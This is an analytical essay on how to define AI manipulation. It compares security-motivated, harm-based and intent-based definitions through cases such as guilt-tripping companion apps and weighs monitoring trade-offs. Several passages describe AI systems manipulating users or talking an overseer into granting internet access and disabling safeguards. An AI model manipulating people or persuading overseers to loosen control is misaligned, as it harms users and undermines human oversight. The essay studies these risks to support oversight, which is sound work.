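# Security-motivated, harm-based and intent-based definitions of AI manipulation

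## What a definition of AI manipulation has to do

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, feel or do something without honest argument or force. Until recently philosophers seldom studied it in its own right, but it came up often in medical ethics, where many hold that a patient's consent is not valid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. It also came up in debates about advertising and politics, and more recently in debates about recommender systems and chatbots. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies cases in which an AI system manipulates people although its designers never meant it to. A language model can learn to manipulate from the human text it trains on, and a system trained on clicks or approval can learn to do so because manipulation gets it more of them.

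Researchers have not settled on a definition, and the candidates differ most over how much to include. A security-motivated definition is deliberately broad, so that it alerts overseers to every case of a kind of influence, including cases that do no harm. Under a harm-based definition, influence is manipulation only if it harms someone or is likely to. Other definitions depend on facts about the system rather than the person influenced. Under an incentive-based definition, manipulation depends on whether influencing the person raises the reward that drives the system's training. Under an intent-based definition, it depends on whether the system chose its behaviour because of the influence it would have. The security-motivated definition is appealing because an overseer might be able to use it without first settling what is good for anybody, but the central dispute is whether that is possible.

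### Persuasion, coercion and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) gives an everyday example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. When his reasons fail to persuade her, he makes her feel guilty for preferring her own plan. People commonly call a guilt trip like this manipulation, though it seems less clear that the label applies if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral and she ought to feel guilty.

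De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found something similar in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. They had the language model GPT-4o play a user who chats for four exchanges and then says goodbye, and sent its messages to six widely used apps. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with one of six tactics for delaying the exit, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or the offer of a selfie. Because the user was a program, the results show how the apps respond to a goodbye but not how those responses affect a person. They also raise the question of whether a definition of manipulation should include attempts that have no victim.

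Manipulation borders on other kinds of influence, including rational persuasion and coercion. To persuade someone rationally is to offer them reasons they can weigh, and to coerce them is to narrow their options until giving in is the only rational choice. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) draws these distinctions and observes that persuasion and coercion both happen openly, since we usually know when somebody is arguing with us or threatening us. It defines manipulation as hidden influence. Carroll and colleagues also sort cases by whether the person knows of the influence. If the person does, they class it as persuasion when the person assents to it and as coercion otherwise.

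But Tonya may see exactly what Irving is doing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to overlook, yet people ordinarily call them manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, but that is hard to believe of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. It seems safer to treat covertness as a common feature of manipulation than as a condition for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, claims only that manipulation is often covert.

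Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might invent a visit from the partner's mother. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, as do Carroll and colleagues. A manipulator can also exploit a person's desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without any falsehood.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, so it counts manipulation as a kind of persuasion. An experiment on persuasion in this sense may therefore have measured some manipulation too. Some influence is neither rational persuasion, coercion nor manipulation. For example, a candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that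 one day's clothes do little to justify, but it would be odd to call that manipulative.

### The four features

Carroll and colleagues describe the possible definitions by four features.

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives during training.
- A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
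- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Influence harms a person, on one account they discuss, if she would have been better off on balance without it.

"Intent" here implies nothing about minds or moral status, and Carroll and colleagues add that it does not relieve designers of responsibility. An evaluator needs different evidence for each feature. The evaluator looks for incentives in the training setup and for intent in whatever the system computes before it acts. Establishing covertness requires finding out what the person knew, and establishing harm requires working out what would have happened otherwise.

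Definitions of manipulation differ in which features they require. Susser and colleagues require intent and covertness. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives a security-motivated definition, which requires that the person's response benefit the system but does not require intent or a bad result for the person.

### Three tests

A definition has to be tractable, meaning that evaluators can apply it with the data and access they have. All four features make this difficult. Outside researchers seldom get access to the recommender systems of large platforms, whose owners have little reason to help anyone demonstrate manipulation. The leading formal accounts of intent depend on what a system predicts and what it values, and both are hard to determine for a language model. Asking people whether a system influenced them may itself prompt them to say yes. Cardiff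 University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a process in which software tries two versions of a web page on visitors and automatically installs the one that works better. A designer who wanted only a good page may end up with an exploitative one, and an evaluator who looked for manipulative intent behind it would find none.

The next test is value-neutrality, and the phrase has two meanings.

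A definition is neutral in verdict if calling something manipulation does not imply that it is wrong, and definitions can be neutral to different degrees. The usual contrast is murder, which some people define as wrongful homicide, so that no murder could be permissible. Kenton and colleagues take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong; they want to know when it occurs so that they can mitigate it where appropriate. Susser and colleagues come close to this. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers but may be justified in doing so. However, they hold that manipulation always involves a harm that some benefit must outweigh. Akbulut and colleagues are less neutral still. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they think manipulation always does process harm, which is harm in how the influence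 works, whatever its consequences.

A definition is neutral in application if an evaluator can decide whether something is manipulation without judging what is good, rational or proper for the person. This requirement is separate from neutrality in verdict and harder to meet. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defended the view that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. An emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. This definition is not neutral in application, because to apply it to Irving, an evaluator must decide how guilty Tonya ought to feel. It is still neutral in verdict, because an evaluator who decides that Irving induced too much guilt may still think he was right to do it, perhaps because he kept her from a dangerous mistake.

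The reverse combination also exists. A regulator could forbid any message that an app sends after a user says goodbye. A clerk could enforce that rule by checking when each message was sent, without judging its effect on anyone's welfare, and every message sent after the goodbye would count as wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when and why is manipulation wrong?). Separating them helps with evaluation but does not by itself remove values from identification. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), for instance, makes "is this manipulation?" a separate stage in its taxonomy, yet its marks of manipulation include exploiting a person's weaknesses to undermine autonomy. To judge whether someone has done that, an evaluator needs some view of how people ought to make decisions.

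The remaining test is which behaviour the definition wrongly flags and which it misses. Judging these errors requires a standard, and ordinary usage is a poor one. Some philosophers hold that manipulation has no sharp boundary and that cases merely resemble the clear examples more or less. Rudolf Carnap's method of explication offers a way around this. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) summarises the method as, roughly, replacing a concept with a similar one that is more useful for theory. If we judge practical definitions by their usefulness too, a definition errs when it fails to serve the purpose for which someone adopted it.

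Definitions of manipulation serve different purposes. One is monitoring, in which a person or program watches a system at work and flags behavior for a closer look. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed case may be the one that matters. Kenton and colleagues reason this way when they say that from a "safety/security mindset" they would rather know about the beneficial cases too. But almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, as Carroll and colleagues remark, so a definition that covered all influence would raise too many alarms to be useful.

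An evaluator who tests a model before release cannot yet observe the harm it may cause. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason to look beyond outcomes, since the model's behaviour is what an evaluator can reliably record at that stage. Evaluators also cannot ethically do participants real harm, so their experiments cannot rely on serious harm as evidence of manipulation.

A court is in nearly the opposite position. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If a court wrongly flags a practice, it punishes someone for something the law had no reason to stop. That is a good reason to use a narrow definition in court, but a weak reason to use one in a monitoring system. People can therefore correctly judge the same definition differently depending on whether they need it for monitoring, evaluation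 or court rulings.

Appealing to a definition's purpose can also become a way to excuse its errors. A defender of a broad definition could answer every counterexample by saying that overseers would want to know about that case too. This answer is credible only if the defender fixed the purpose before anyone counted errors, and if that purpose took into account the harm false alarms do.

### Six cases

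Six cases from this literature pull the definitions apart.

Graphic smoking warnings work by provoking fear and disgust, possibly without telling smokers anything new. Some philosophers say the warnings bypass rational decision-making. It is far from obvious that they manipulate anyone, and they probably benefit smokers.

An opt-out organ donation default registers people as donors unless they say otherwise. This greatly increases registrations because changing a default takes effort and people tend to leave it alone. (Carroll and colleagues, who use the example, call this default "opt-in".) The benefit goes mostly to strangers who need organs, so asking whether the influence was good for the person influenced largely misses the policy's purpose. Defenders of this kind of gentle steering, called nudging, say that every form must have some default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies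 that the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse every deliberate use of it. Its example is a traveller on a packed subway train, where some jostling is inevitable, who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

A tutor system chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises and earns reward when the pupil learns. It therefore has an incentive to change the pupil's beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues note that it would be useless if it did not act on it. Some researchers have proposed classing all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it is harmful. That definition would count the tutor as manipulative even if the pupil had asked for the lessons.

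A story that plays on emotions may affect its readers much as a manipulator does, by frightening them or leading them to a false belief that a twist then overturns. Kenton and colleagues call it a notable downside that their definition covers such entertainment, but they suggest that the definition might not cover some of these cases if the system makes clear that it is telling a story.

Suppose an AI system tries to keep a traveller from flying by describing several recent plane crashes, all of them real. If this is manipulation, it lies in the selection of crashes and in what the traveller will infer from it about the risk of flying.

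The last case is an AI that talks an overseer into giving it more access. Kenton and colleagues describe a language system that convinces its human gatekeeper to give it unrestricted internet access or connect it to physical equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight in scenarios where people lose control of them. The conversation may not harm the overseer, and any damage may come much later and fall on other people. If the system's arguments are both good and honest, the conversation counts as rational persuasion under the accounts above, but detecting it would still be a top priority for a security team.

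## The security-motivated definition and the behaviour it flags

*Alignment of Language Agents*, in which Kenton and colleagues give their definition, is about accidents involving machine-learning systems that act only by producing text. It covers what can go wrong when a designer makes a mistake in the training data, the reward or the training process. It does not cover deliberate misuse, such as using a chatbot to write fraudulent job applications. The definition therefore has to apply to manipulative behaviour that a system learned without anyone wanting it to.

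Under this definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. A person registers something from the agent.
2. The person responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) has at least one of these causes: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the agent would make refusal costly.

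In the paper's examples, an AI agent uses Irving's tactics. It might flatter the user, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on its advice, or threaten to stop talking to her.

Philosophers had already proposed each of the three causes as a complete account of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problems with each. Bypassing deliberation is too narrow an account if it means what people imagine subliminal advertising does, since Tonya keeps deliberating throughout and none of Irving's tactics would qualify. If it means any non-rational influence, it is too broad, because even dressing up for an interview would qualify. Inducing a faulty belief, desire or emotion seems to describe a guilt trip fairly well, but not charm or nagging. Pressure is a good description of nagging but a poor one of trickery. Kenton and colleagues respond by joining all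 three with "or", much as the philosopher Joel Rudinow joined deception and pressure in 1978.

The Encyclopedia objects that such definitions, which join several accounts with "or", don't explain what makes all these tactics one phenomenon. An overseer can accept this, but there is also a practical problem. A combined definition includes cases that one account misses and another covers, but it also includes every case that any of them wrongly counts as manipulation.

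The definition's breadth is clearest in its treatment of pressure. Philosophers who explain manipulation as pressure usually mean pressure that falls short of coercion, but Kenton and colleagues set no upper limit on the penalty for refusing. Blackmail therefore counts as manipulation, which suits a security team well enough. They set no lower limit either, so the definition also covers a tutoring program that won't open the next unit until the pupil finishes the current one, which few people would want flagged.

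### Why intent and detriment are missing

The framework comes from biology. In their 2005 book on animal communication, William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki define deception without reference to what an animal thinks. Suppose a bird gives an alarm call when there is no hawk, the other birds scatter, and the caller eats the food they left. The call counts as deception because the other birds' response benefited the caller and would have been appropriate if there had been a hawk. Kenton and colleagues apply this definition to AI, adding that withholding a signal can also deceive, and they define manipulation in a similar way.

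The security-motivated definition leaves out intent because intent is difficult to ascribe to existing AI systems and may remain so for future ones. Another reason comes from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it, which seems a better reason to leave out intent.

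Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent includes too much. During training, a system often tries actions partly at random to learn which earn reward. It might happen on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded, and it seems odd to call an accident manipulation. This objection would be serious in court but is weak for monitoring, because reward makes a system more likely to repeat an action, and an overseer would want to see the accidental behaviour before the system learned to repeat it.

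The definition also doesn't require detriment to the person, but for a different reason. The philosopher Anne Barnhill had defined manipulation as inducing faulty states in ways that are typically not in the person's interest. Kenton and colleagues keep the faulty states but drop the condition about the person's interest, for the same reason that they count white lies as deception. They want to know whether an AI's statements are true even when an untrue one would help the listener, and they expect that an AI can usually help people without deceiving them. Their "safety/security mindset" extends this reasoning to manipulation, so frightening pictures of what smoking does count as manipulative even if they help the person who sees them.

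The security-motivated definition of manipulation is morally neutral, which has a precedent outside philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence", and a neutral term may suit scientific work better than one that carries blame. But someone still has to decide which manipulation is wrong and why. In an oversight system, that is whoever reads the alarms.

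### The benefit clause

Suppose an agent tells a traveller the wrong departure time and she misses her train. If her missing it doesn't advance the agent's objective, Kenton and colleagues call this an error. They distinguish errors from manipulation because the remedies differ. Errors have many causes, including chance, and designers may never eliminate them all. But designers choose what benefits an AI system, so they can try to remove the reward for manipulating people. Biologists have to infer benefit from evolutionary fitness, which can be hard to measure, whereas developers often have the objective written down.

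That works only if the written objective is the right one to use. Kenton and colleagues offer two ways to define benefit. It can mean a better score on the objective that trained the system, such as lower loss or higher reward. It can also mean progress towards whatever objective the system seems to pursue in situations unlike its training, which may not be the one its designers gave it. Tarsney thinks the training objective is too narrow a guide, and that inferring an objective from behaviour brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to AI. Both objections seem right. An evaluator who must infer a system's objective faces much the same problem that leaving out intent was supposed to avoid, and an outside evaluator who does not know the training objective has to infer one.

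Carroll and colleagues raise the harder problem of imitation. A language model learns to predict the next word in text that includes novels and forum threads full of guilt trips. If the model later makes a user feel guilty for logging off and she stays, her staying does not improve its predictions of the training text, so it does not benefit the model under the training objective. The definition therefore classes the guilt trip as an error, like the wrong train time. But the guilt trip is not random, since the model may do the same in any conversation that resembles the ones it learned from.

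Carroll and colleagues conclude that understanding a system's incentives requires looking at the entire training setup, not only the objective. This is good advice for finding the source of the behaviour, but it does not fix the clause. If we learn that the model copied its guilt trip from a novel, we know why it happened, but we have not shown that it benefited the model.

The definition could be widened to include more beneficiaries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a case of particular concern, in which an assistant subverts a user's deliberation in a way likely to favour the AI, its designers or a third party. The copied guilt trip would then count if the chatbot's owner earns money from time spent online, but not if nobody gains from it. An overseer who mainly wants to tell systematic manipulation from accidents could run many similar conversations and check whether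 the behaviour recurs. This requires access to the model but not a theory of the model's goals.

The clause can also include too much when a system learns from users' approval, because almost any response that pleases the user benefits the system. Whether a response counts as manipulation then depends on the three causes, one of which, bypassed deliberation, is broad. Tarsney points out that an AI speaker might be so trustworthy that people act on its advice without deliberating. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes a similar point about testimony in general, and about mental shortcuts that people are often right to rely on.

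Someone might ask an assistant whether it will rain, believe the answer, take an umbrella and give the assistant a thumbs-up. She did not deliberate, and her response raised the assistant's reward, so the definition, read literally, makes the forecast manipulative. Such harmless exchanges must be far more common than the jokes and plot twists that Kenton and colleagues worry about. They could reply that trusting a reliable source does not bypass deliberation in the sense they mean. But an overseer would then need to know which sources deserve trust, and it is doubtful that anyone could apply "bypassed" and "faulty" without such judgements.

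### Whether the three causes are harms

Carroll and colleagues describe the three causes as "specific notions of harm". In their view, the definition risks labelling a harmless scenario, such as a story that plays on emotions, as harmful.

The text does not support this reading if harm means outcome harm. Kenton and colleagues call such entertainment "presumably harmless" in the same sentence that counts it as manipulative, so they are unlikely to think that manipulation implies harm. They also say outright that the definition includes behaviour that is not necessarily to the person's detriment. The reading also fits poorly with an account of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, on which something harms a person if they would have been better off without it. A smoker who quits because of a frightening picture is better off for having seen it.

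The reading is more plausible if it concerns process harm. Anyone who believes that bypassing a person's judgement harms her, whatever the outcome, will see harm in at least the first two causes and probably in pressure as well. But Kenton and colleagues do not state that belief, and they would need it only to argue that manipulation is always bad, a question they leave open. Their definition is therefore not harm-based, although a reader who holds that belief could use it as if it were.

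### The six cases

To apply the definition to the six cases from the previous section, we have to imagine that a language agent is responsible for each of them and that its objective rewards the response in question.

| Case | Response that benefits the agent | Possible cause | Does the definition flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic smoking warnings | The smoker quits | Bypassed deliberation | Yes, if fear bypasses deliberation |
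| Opt-out organ donation | The person stays registered | Bypassed deliberation | Yes, if inertia bypasses deliberation |
| Maths tutor | The pupil learns | None | No |
| Emotional story | The reader gives a high rating | Faulty belief or emotion | Yes, though a label may change this |
| True plane crashes | The traveller stays at home | Faulty belief about risk | Yes |
| Request for more access | The overseer agrees | Depends on the arguments | Not if they are honest and sound |

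We have to assume that the agent gains from the person's response. If it doesn't, none of the six cases counts as manipulation, however the agent influenced the person. A printed warning on a cigarette packet does not count either, because there is no agent to benefit. In the organ donation case, we also have to count doing nothing as a response, because that is how the person stays registered.

The security-motivated definition does not flag the tutor as manipulative, because the pupil learns by working through the exercises, which neither bypasses deliberation nor leaves the pupil with a faulty belief. The definition therefore does not cover every kind of influence, which makes it better than proposals to class all intentional influence as manipulative.

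The suggestion that a clear label might exempt entertainment works better for some stories than others. A reader who knows that a ghost story is fiction will not come away believing in the ghost. But a plot twist relies on a false belief about the plot, and a joke may need the listener to expect a different ending, and a label does not remove those beliefs. One could argue that they are not faulty, because holding them for a while is part of enjoying the story, but that argument depends on a judgement about what stories are for.

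The definition correctly flags the plane-crash case. If the traveller concludes from true stories that flying is far more dangerous than it is, she has adopted a faulty belief. The case also meets the paper's definition of deception, because staying at home would be appropriate if the stories showed what they seem to show.

The definition flags an agent that lies to its overseer or threatens him, but misses one that gives him sound and honest reasons for connecting it to the internet, because no cause applies. A security team would want to know about this conversation more than about any of the others.

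The definition also misses failed attempts. It requires the person to respond in a way that benefits the agent, so a guilt trip doesn't count as manipulation if the gatekeeper sees through it and refuses. It also excludes the farewells that companion apps sent to a simulated user, because no human responded to them. Overseers would surely want to hear about a failed attempt on a gatekeeper, if only because the next one might succeed. Tarsney avoids the problem by defining manipulation in terms of what a statement tends to do to its audience, and Kenton and colleagues could adopt the same wording without losing much.

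A definition can also serve a security team by specifying what the behaviour threatens. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) defines a manipulation attack as an AI system's use of manipulative strategies to undermine safety guardrails, which allows it to pursue potentially harmful goals that deviate from its designated purpose.

### The price of false alarms

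How much it matters that a definition flags forecasts and ghost stories depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but a hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose a system holds 1,000,000 conversations, and the overseer would want to act on 10,000 of them. A broad rule catches 95% of those 10,000 and flags 20% of the other 990,000, while a narrow rule catches 50% and flags 1%.

| Invented figures | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
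|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9,500 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | 198,000 | 9,900 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 5,000 |
| True alarms as a share of all alarms | 4.6% | 33.6% |

The broad rule catches 4,500 more cases but adds 188,100 false alarms, or about 42 for each extra case. It is therefore the better choice when missing a case is more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. If a reviewer needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm, each extra case takes about two hours of work. That is worthwhile if the case is a system persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard, but not if it is a pushy product recommendation.

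Johnson (2013) states the general principle of error management. When one kind of error is worse than the other and we cannot tell which situation we are in, it can be better to lean towards the less serious error. Smoke alarms are the standard example. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, applies the same reasoning to defensive responses such as anxiety. He reports that he at first did not believe his own calculations, which showed that when a defence does little harm, false alarms should vastly outnumber responses to real danger.

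This is the best argument for a broad definition, but it depends on how common dangerous conversations are. If only 1,000 of the million conversations were dangerous, and the two rules still flagged the same percentages of dangerous and harmless conversations, the broad rule would raise about 422 extra false alarms for each extra case it caught, instead of 42.

Intrusion detection systems, which watch computer networks for attacks, also have this problem. Axelsson (1999) argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, give an example in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. The slides add that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable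 the system or ignore it.

That last possibility changes the calculation, because an alarm helps only if someone reads it. Suppose the overseer can review 15,000 conversations. Reviewers can read every alarm the narrow rule raises and find all 5,000 true ones. If they read 15,000 of the broad rule's 207,500 alarms at random, they will find about 690 true ones. The broad rule finds more than the narrow one only when reviewers can read more than about 109,000 alarms. An overseer with plenty of reviewers, or a cheap and reliable program to sort the alarms first, should therefore prefer the broad rule. One with a small team should prefer the narrow rule, even if every missed case is serious.

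A broad definition that works well for choosing which conversations to read may work badly for deciding what to forbid. The two-hour figure assumes that someone only reads the flagged conversation. If an alarm blocks the message instead, 198,000 false alarms would stop many people from getting their story or forecast. If developers use the alarms to penalise the system in training, they may teach it not to tell stories.

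Percentages also don't show which cases a rule misses. A narrow rule that required visible harm to the user would tend to miss conversations where the harm comes later or falls on someone else, such as the one where the overseer grants internet access. If the 5,000 missed cases include most attempts of that kind, the narrow rule is worse than the table suggests.

These calculations require someone to first separate the 10,000 conversations that matter from the 990,000 that do not. Kenton and colleagues leave that judgement to a later stage, when overseers mitigate manipulation "if appropriate". This arrangement is sensible, but anyone who wants to know how well a security-motivated definition works must first decide which influence is bad.

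## Whether manipulation can be identified without value judgements

Applying a definition of manipulation might not require a judgement about which influence is bad, but measuring how well the definition works does. Philosophers have mostly argued about the related question of whether "manipulation" is a moral term by definition.

### Whether the word condemns

Allen Wood thinks manipulation should be defined without value judgements. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, it would explain nothing to say that someone acted wrongly because he manipulated another person. Wood wants the word to refer to facts about what someone did, which people can then use as reasons for condemning or excusing him. Most philosophers share this preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wood treats exploitation the same way in *Exploitation* (2009). He thinks it is nearly always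 bad but not unjust by definition, so a society could be fundamentally just and still pervasively exploitative.

Some examples support Wood's view. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an FBI interrogator, uses one of his usual tactics to make her say where it is. Most people would agree that he manipulated her and that he was right to. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan gives a milder example from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Tom pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence, and his friends pay him for the chance to do it. Greenspan suggests we might call this benign manipulation.

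Marcia Baron starts from character instead of single acts. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, in Aristotle's sense, in how much we try to influence other people, when, and for what ends. The opposite vice is holding back when we should step in, for instance by letting someone drive home drunk. On this view, calling a person manipulative requires some idea of how much influence would have been right. The Encyclopedia doubts that this is enough to define manipulation, because coercion is also an excess of influence, and so is repeating sound arguments to someone who has asked you to stop.

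Baron and Wood disagree less than this suggests. Baron has defended the view that we should presume manipulation wrong, though the presumption can fail altogether, as it does for misdirection in sport, or something more important can outweigh the wrong, as in the interrogator's case. On this view, an act can be manipulation without being wrong, which is all that neutrality in verdict requires. Shlomo Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments.

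But Wood wants a non-moral term so that the word refers to objective facts. This requires that evaluators can identify manipulation without making value judgements, as well as that calling something manipulation leaves open whether it is wrong. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account of coercion "moralized" if it makes coercion depend on prior normative judgements. An account of manipulation is moralised in that sense if it contains a word that an evaluator cannot apply without such a judgement.

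### The words that carry the norms

If manipulation means bypassing reason, identifying it requires a value judgement about what counts as reasonable. A surgeon might tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate, knowing that fewer patients agree when told it has a 10% fatality rate. The patient hears a true figure and thinks it over. Whether the surgeon has bypassed the patient's reason depends on whether it is reasonable to be swayed by the wording.

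A definition that counts every non-rational influence as bypassing reason is too broad, as the interview clothes example showed. A defender can reply that some emotional appeals, such as invoking the Golden Rule, are rational. The evaluator must then decide which appeals are rational, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

In more recent versions, manipulation interferes with a person's ability to respond to reasons but need not bypass anything. Massimo Renzo has developed the idea in most detail. The Encyclopedia raises the question of which reasons he means. If Irving guilt-trips Tonya into visiting her sick father, he may improve her response to moral reasons and worsen her response to reasons of self-interest. The account does not settle whether he manipulated her until somebody ranks the two kinds of reasons.

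The trickery account requires an evaluator to decide whether a mental state is "faulty", and how much value judgement this takes depends on the kind of state. For Noggle in 1996, a belief falls short of its ideal if it is false, which an evaluator can often check without consulting anyone's values. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something less relevant to her choice, so the evaluator has to decide what is relevant. Emotions require still more judgement. An overseer who looked only for false beliefs would make few value judgements, but would miss most guilt trips.

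One way around this is to use the manipulator's own standard. Some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, count influence as trickery when the influencer regards the resulting mental state as faulty. Iago knows that Othello's suspicions are baseless, so his influence counts as trickery without anyone else deciding how jealous a husband should be. However, a zealot who sincerely believes that everybody ought to feel as guilty as he makes them feel would not count as a manipulator by this standard. To apply it to a language model, an evaluator would also need to know what the model takes to be true or fitting. Other philosophers use an objective standard of faultiness, which the evaluator has to supply.

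Barnhill also requires that the influence typically work against the person's interest, which calls for another judgement. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and stays away because Irving manipulates her. This seems to be manipulation even though it is good for her. Barnhill could answer that the tactic is typically bad for people, even if it helped Tonya. But an evaluator then has to decide what is good for people and which cases to compare this one with.

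Noggle, who also wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, tried in 2025 to explain nagging and other forms of pressure in the same way as trickery. He argued that pressure makes people choose akratically, against their own better judgement, and that this is a mistake too. An akratic choice is a mistake by the person's own standards, so an evaluator could ask her what she thought best and compare it with what she did. It is less clear that pressure works this way. A parent who gives in to a child's nagging and buys a phone may have sensibly decided that an end to the nagging is worth the money.

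Defining manipulation as hidden influence looks like a more promising way to avoid value judgements, because whether somebody is aware of something is a matter of fact. Susser and colleagues require that the target is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become so. But deciding what counts as "easily" involves a value judgement. If a shop explains on page nine of its terms that it shows each customer whatever she tends to buy on impulse, whether she could easily have found out depends partly on how much reading we expect of customers. Some defenders try to include open tactics such as peer pressure by requiring only that the intention be hidden, but adolescents who press a friend to smoke do not hide their intention.

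Alan Strudler suggested a version that needs less judgement. He thinks it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour as intended only because she is unaware of the chain. An evaluator could test this by explaining the chain to some people and seeing whether it still works on them. An organ donation default passes if as many people stay registered after learning why officials chose it. This account is about as neutral in application as any the philosophers offer, but it counts many harmless things as manipulation. Surprise parties and plot twists, for example, work only because people don't know about them in advance.

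The remaining account, Michael Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by means that the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain. His example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which picks videos to keep people watching, not to show them why a video deserves their time. Nobody needs to have intended this; it is enough that the system's function is to hold attention. Klenk wants a single criterion because several can place conflicting demands on designers. In an earlier post for Cardiff University, he gives the example of a designer whose efforts to be transparent conflict with preventing harm.

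The hard case for Klenk, which he takes from Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win votes. He accepts that she is a manipulator. Many people would say that the voters got what they should have, whatever her motives. A defender of Klenk can reply that she would lie if lies worked better, and that an overseer of AI systems would want to know whether the same is true of a system.

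Klenk's account is also unusual in applying the judgement to a system's training objective rather than to its outputs. If developers train a system only to keep people watching, an evaluator can establish its indifference from that objective, without assessing any videos. But everything the system recommends then counts as manipulation, including videos people are glad to have seen. If the developers add a reward for informing people, someone has to decide what counts as informing them well. Klenk admits that the ideal of revealing reasons needs more specification, and that his view risks classing too much generative AI as manipulative.

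### The sceptical argument

Philosophers tend to treat these difficulties as reasons to look for a better account, but some researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, suspect that none exists. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that nobody objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation, while most people object to brainwashing, and asks what we should think if the two turned out to be the same.

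Elsewhere he argues that manipulation and explanation cannot be separated without appeal to human values. The argument has five steps:

1. Almost any AI system with goals has a reason to influence people. This includes a friendly one, which at the very least wants them to be happy.
2. A system that explains something honestly will simplify, leave things out and emphasise what helps. A clever manipulator does all of this too.
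3. Truthfulness does not separate them, because a system can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present and in what order.
4. The only remaining difference is whether the person understands the situation better at the end.
5. Measuring understanding requires a judgement about what was worth understanding. A system that earns reward for producing understanding is also earning reward for putting people into a particular mental state.

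The fourth step is the weakest. The two behaviours look alike, but it doesn't follow that only their results differ, because they may also differ in how the speaker chose what to say. Klenk's account is about how that choice is made, and an overseer with access to a system's training might learn something about it.

Improving someone's understanding doesn't rule out manipulation either. Suppose a diner rates restaurant A at 7 out of 10 and restaurant B at 8, when they deserve 4 and 5. Someone who wants her to eat at A shows her enough honest reviews of B to lower her rating of B to 5. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she chooses A, the worse restaurant, as that person intended.

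Teachers can measure understanding because somebody has already decided what pupils should know about, say, the French Revolution, and examiners rely on that decision when they mark essays. Most conversations between a person and a chatbot have no such syllabus, so the example of teaching does not refute the fifth step. Armstrong's claim concerns only the boundary between manipulation and explanation. He accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation and that banning particular practices could help.

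A further argument is that people don't always have settled values. Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. In the survey, 36% agreed, but 73% agreed when they were first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer gave people's real values, because many of them had no settled value on this question. Choosing a rule to decide between the answers would itself be a value judgement.

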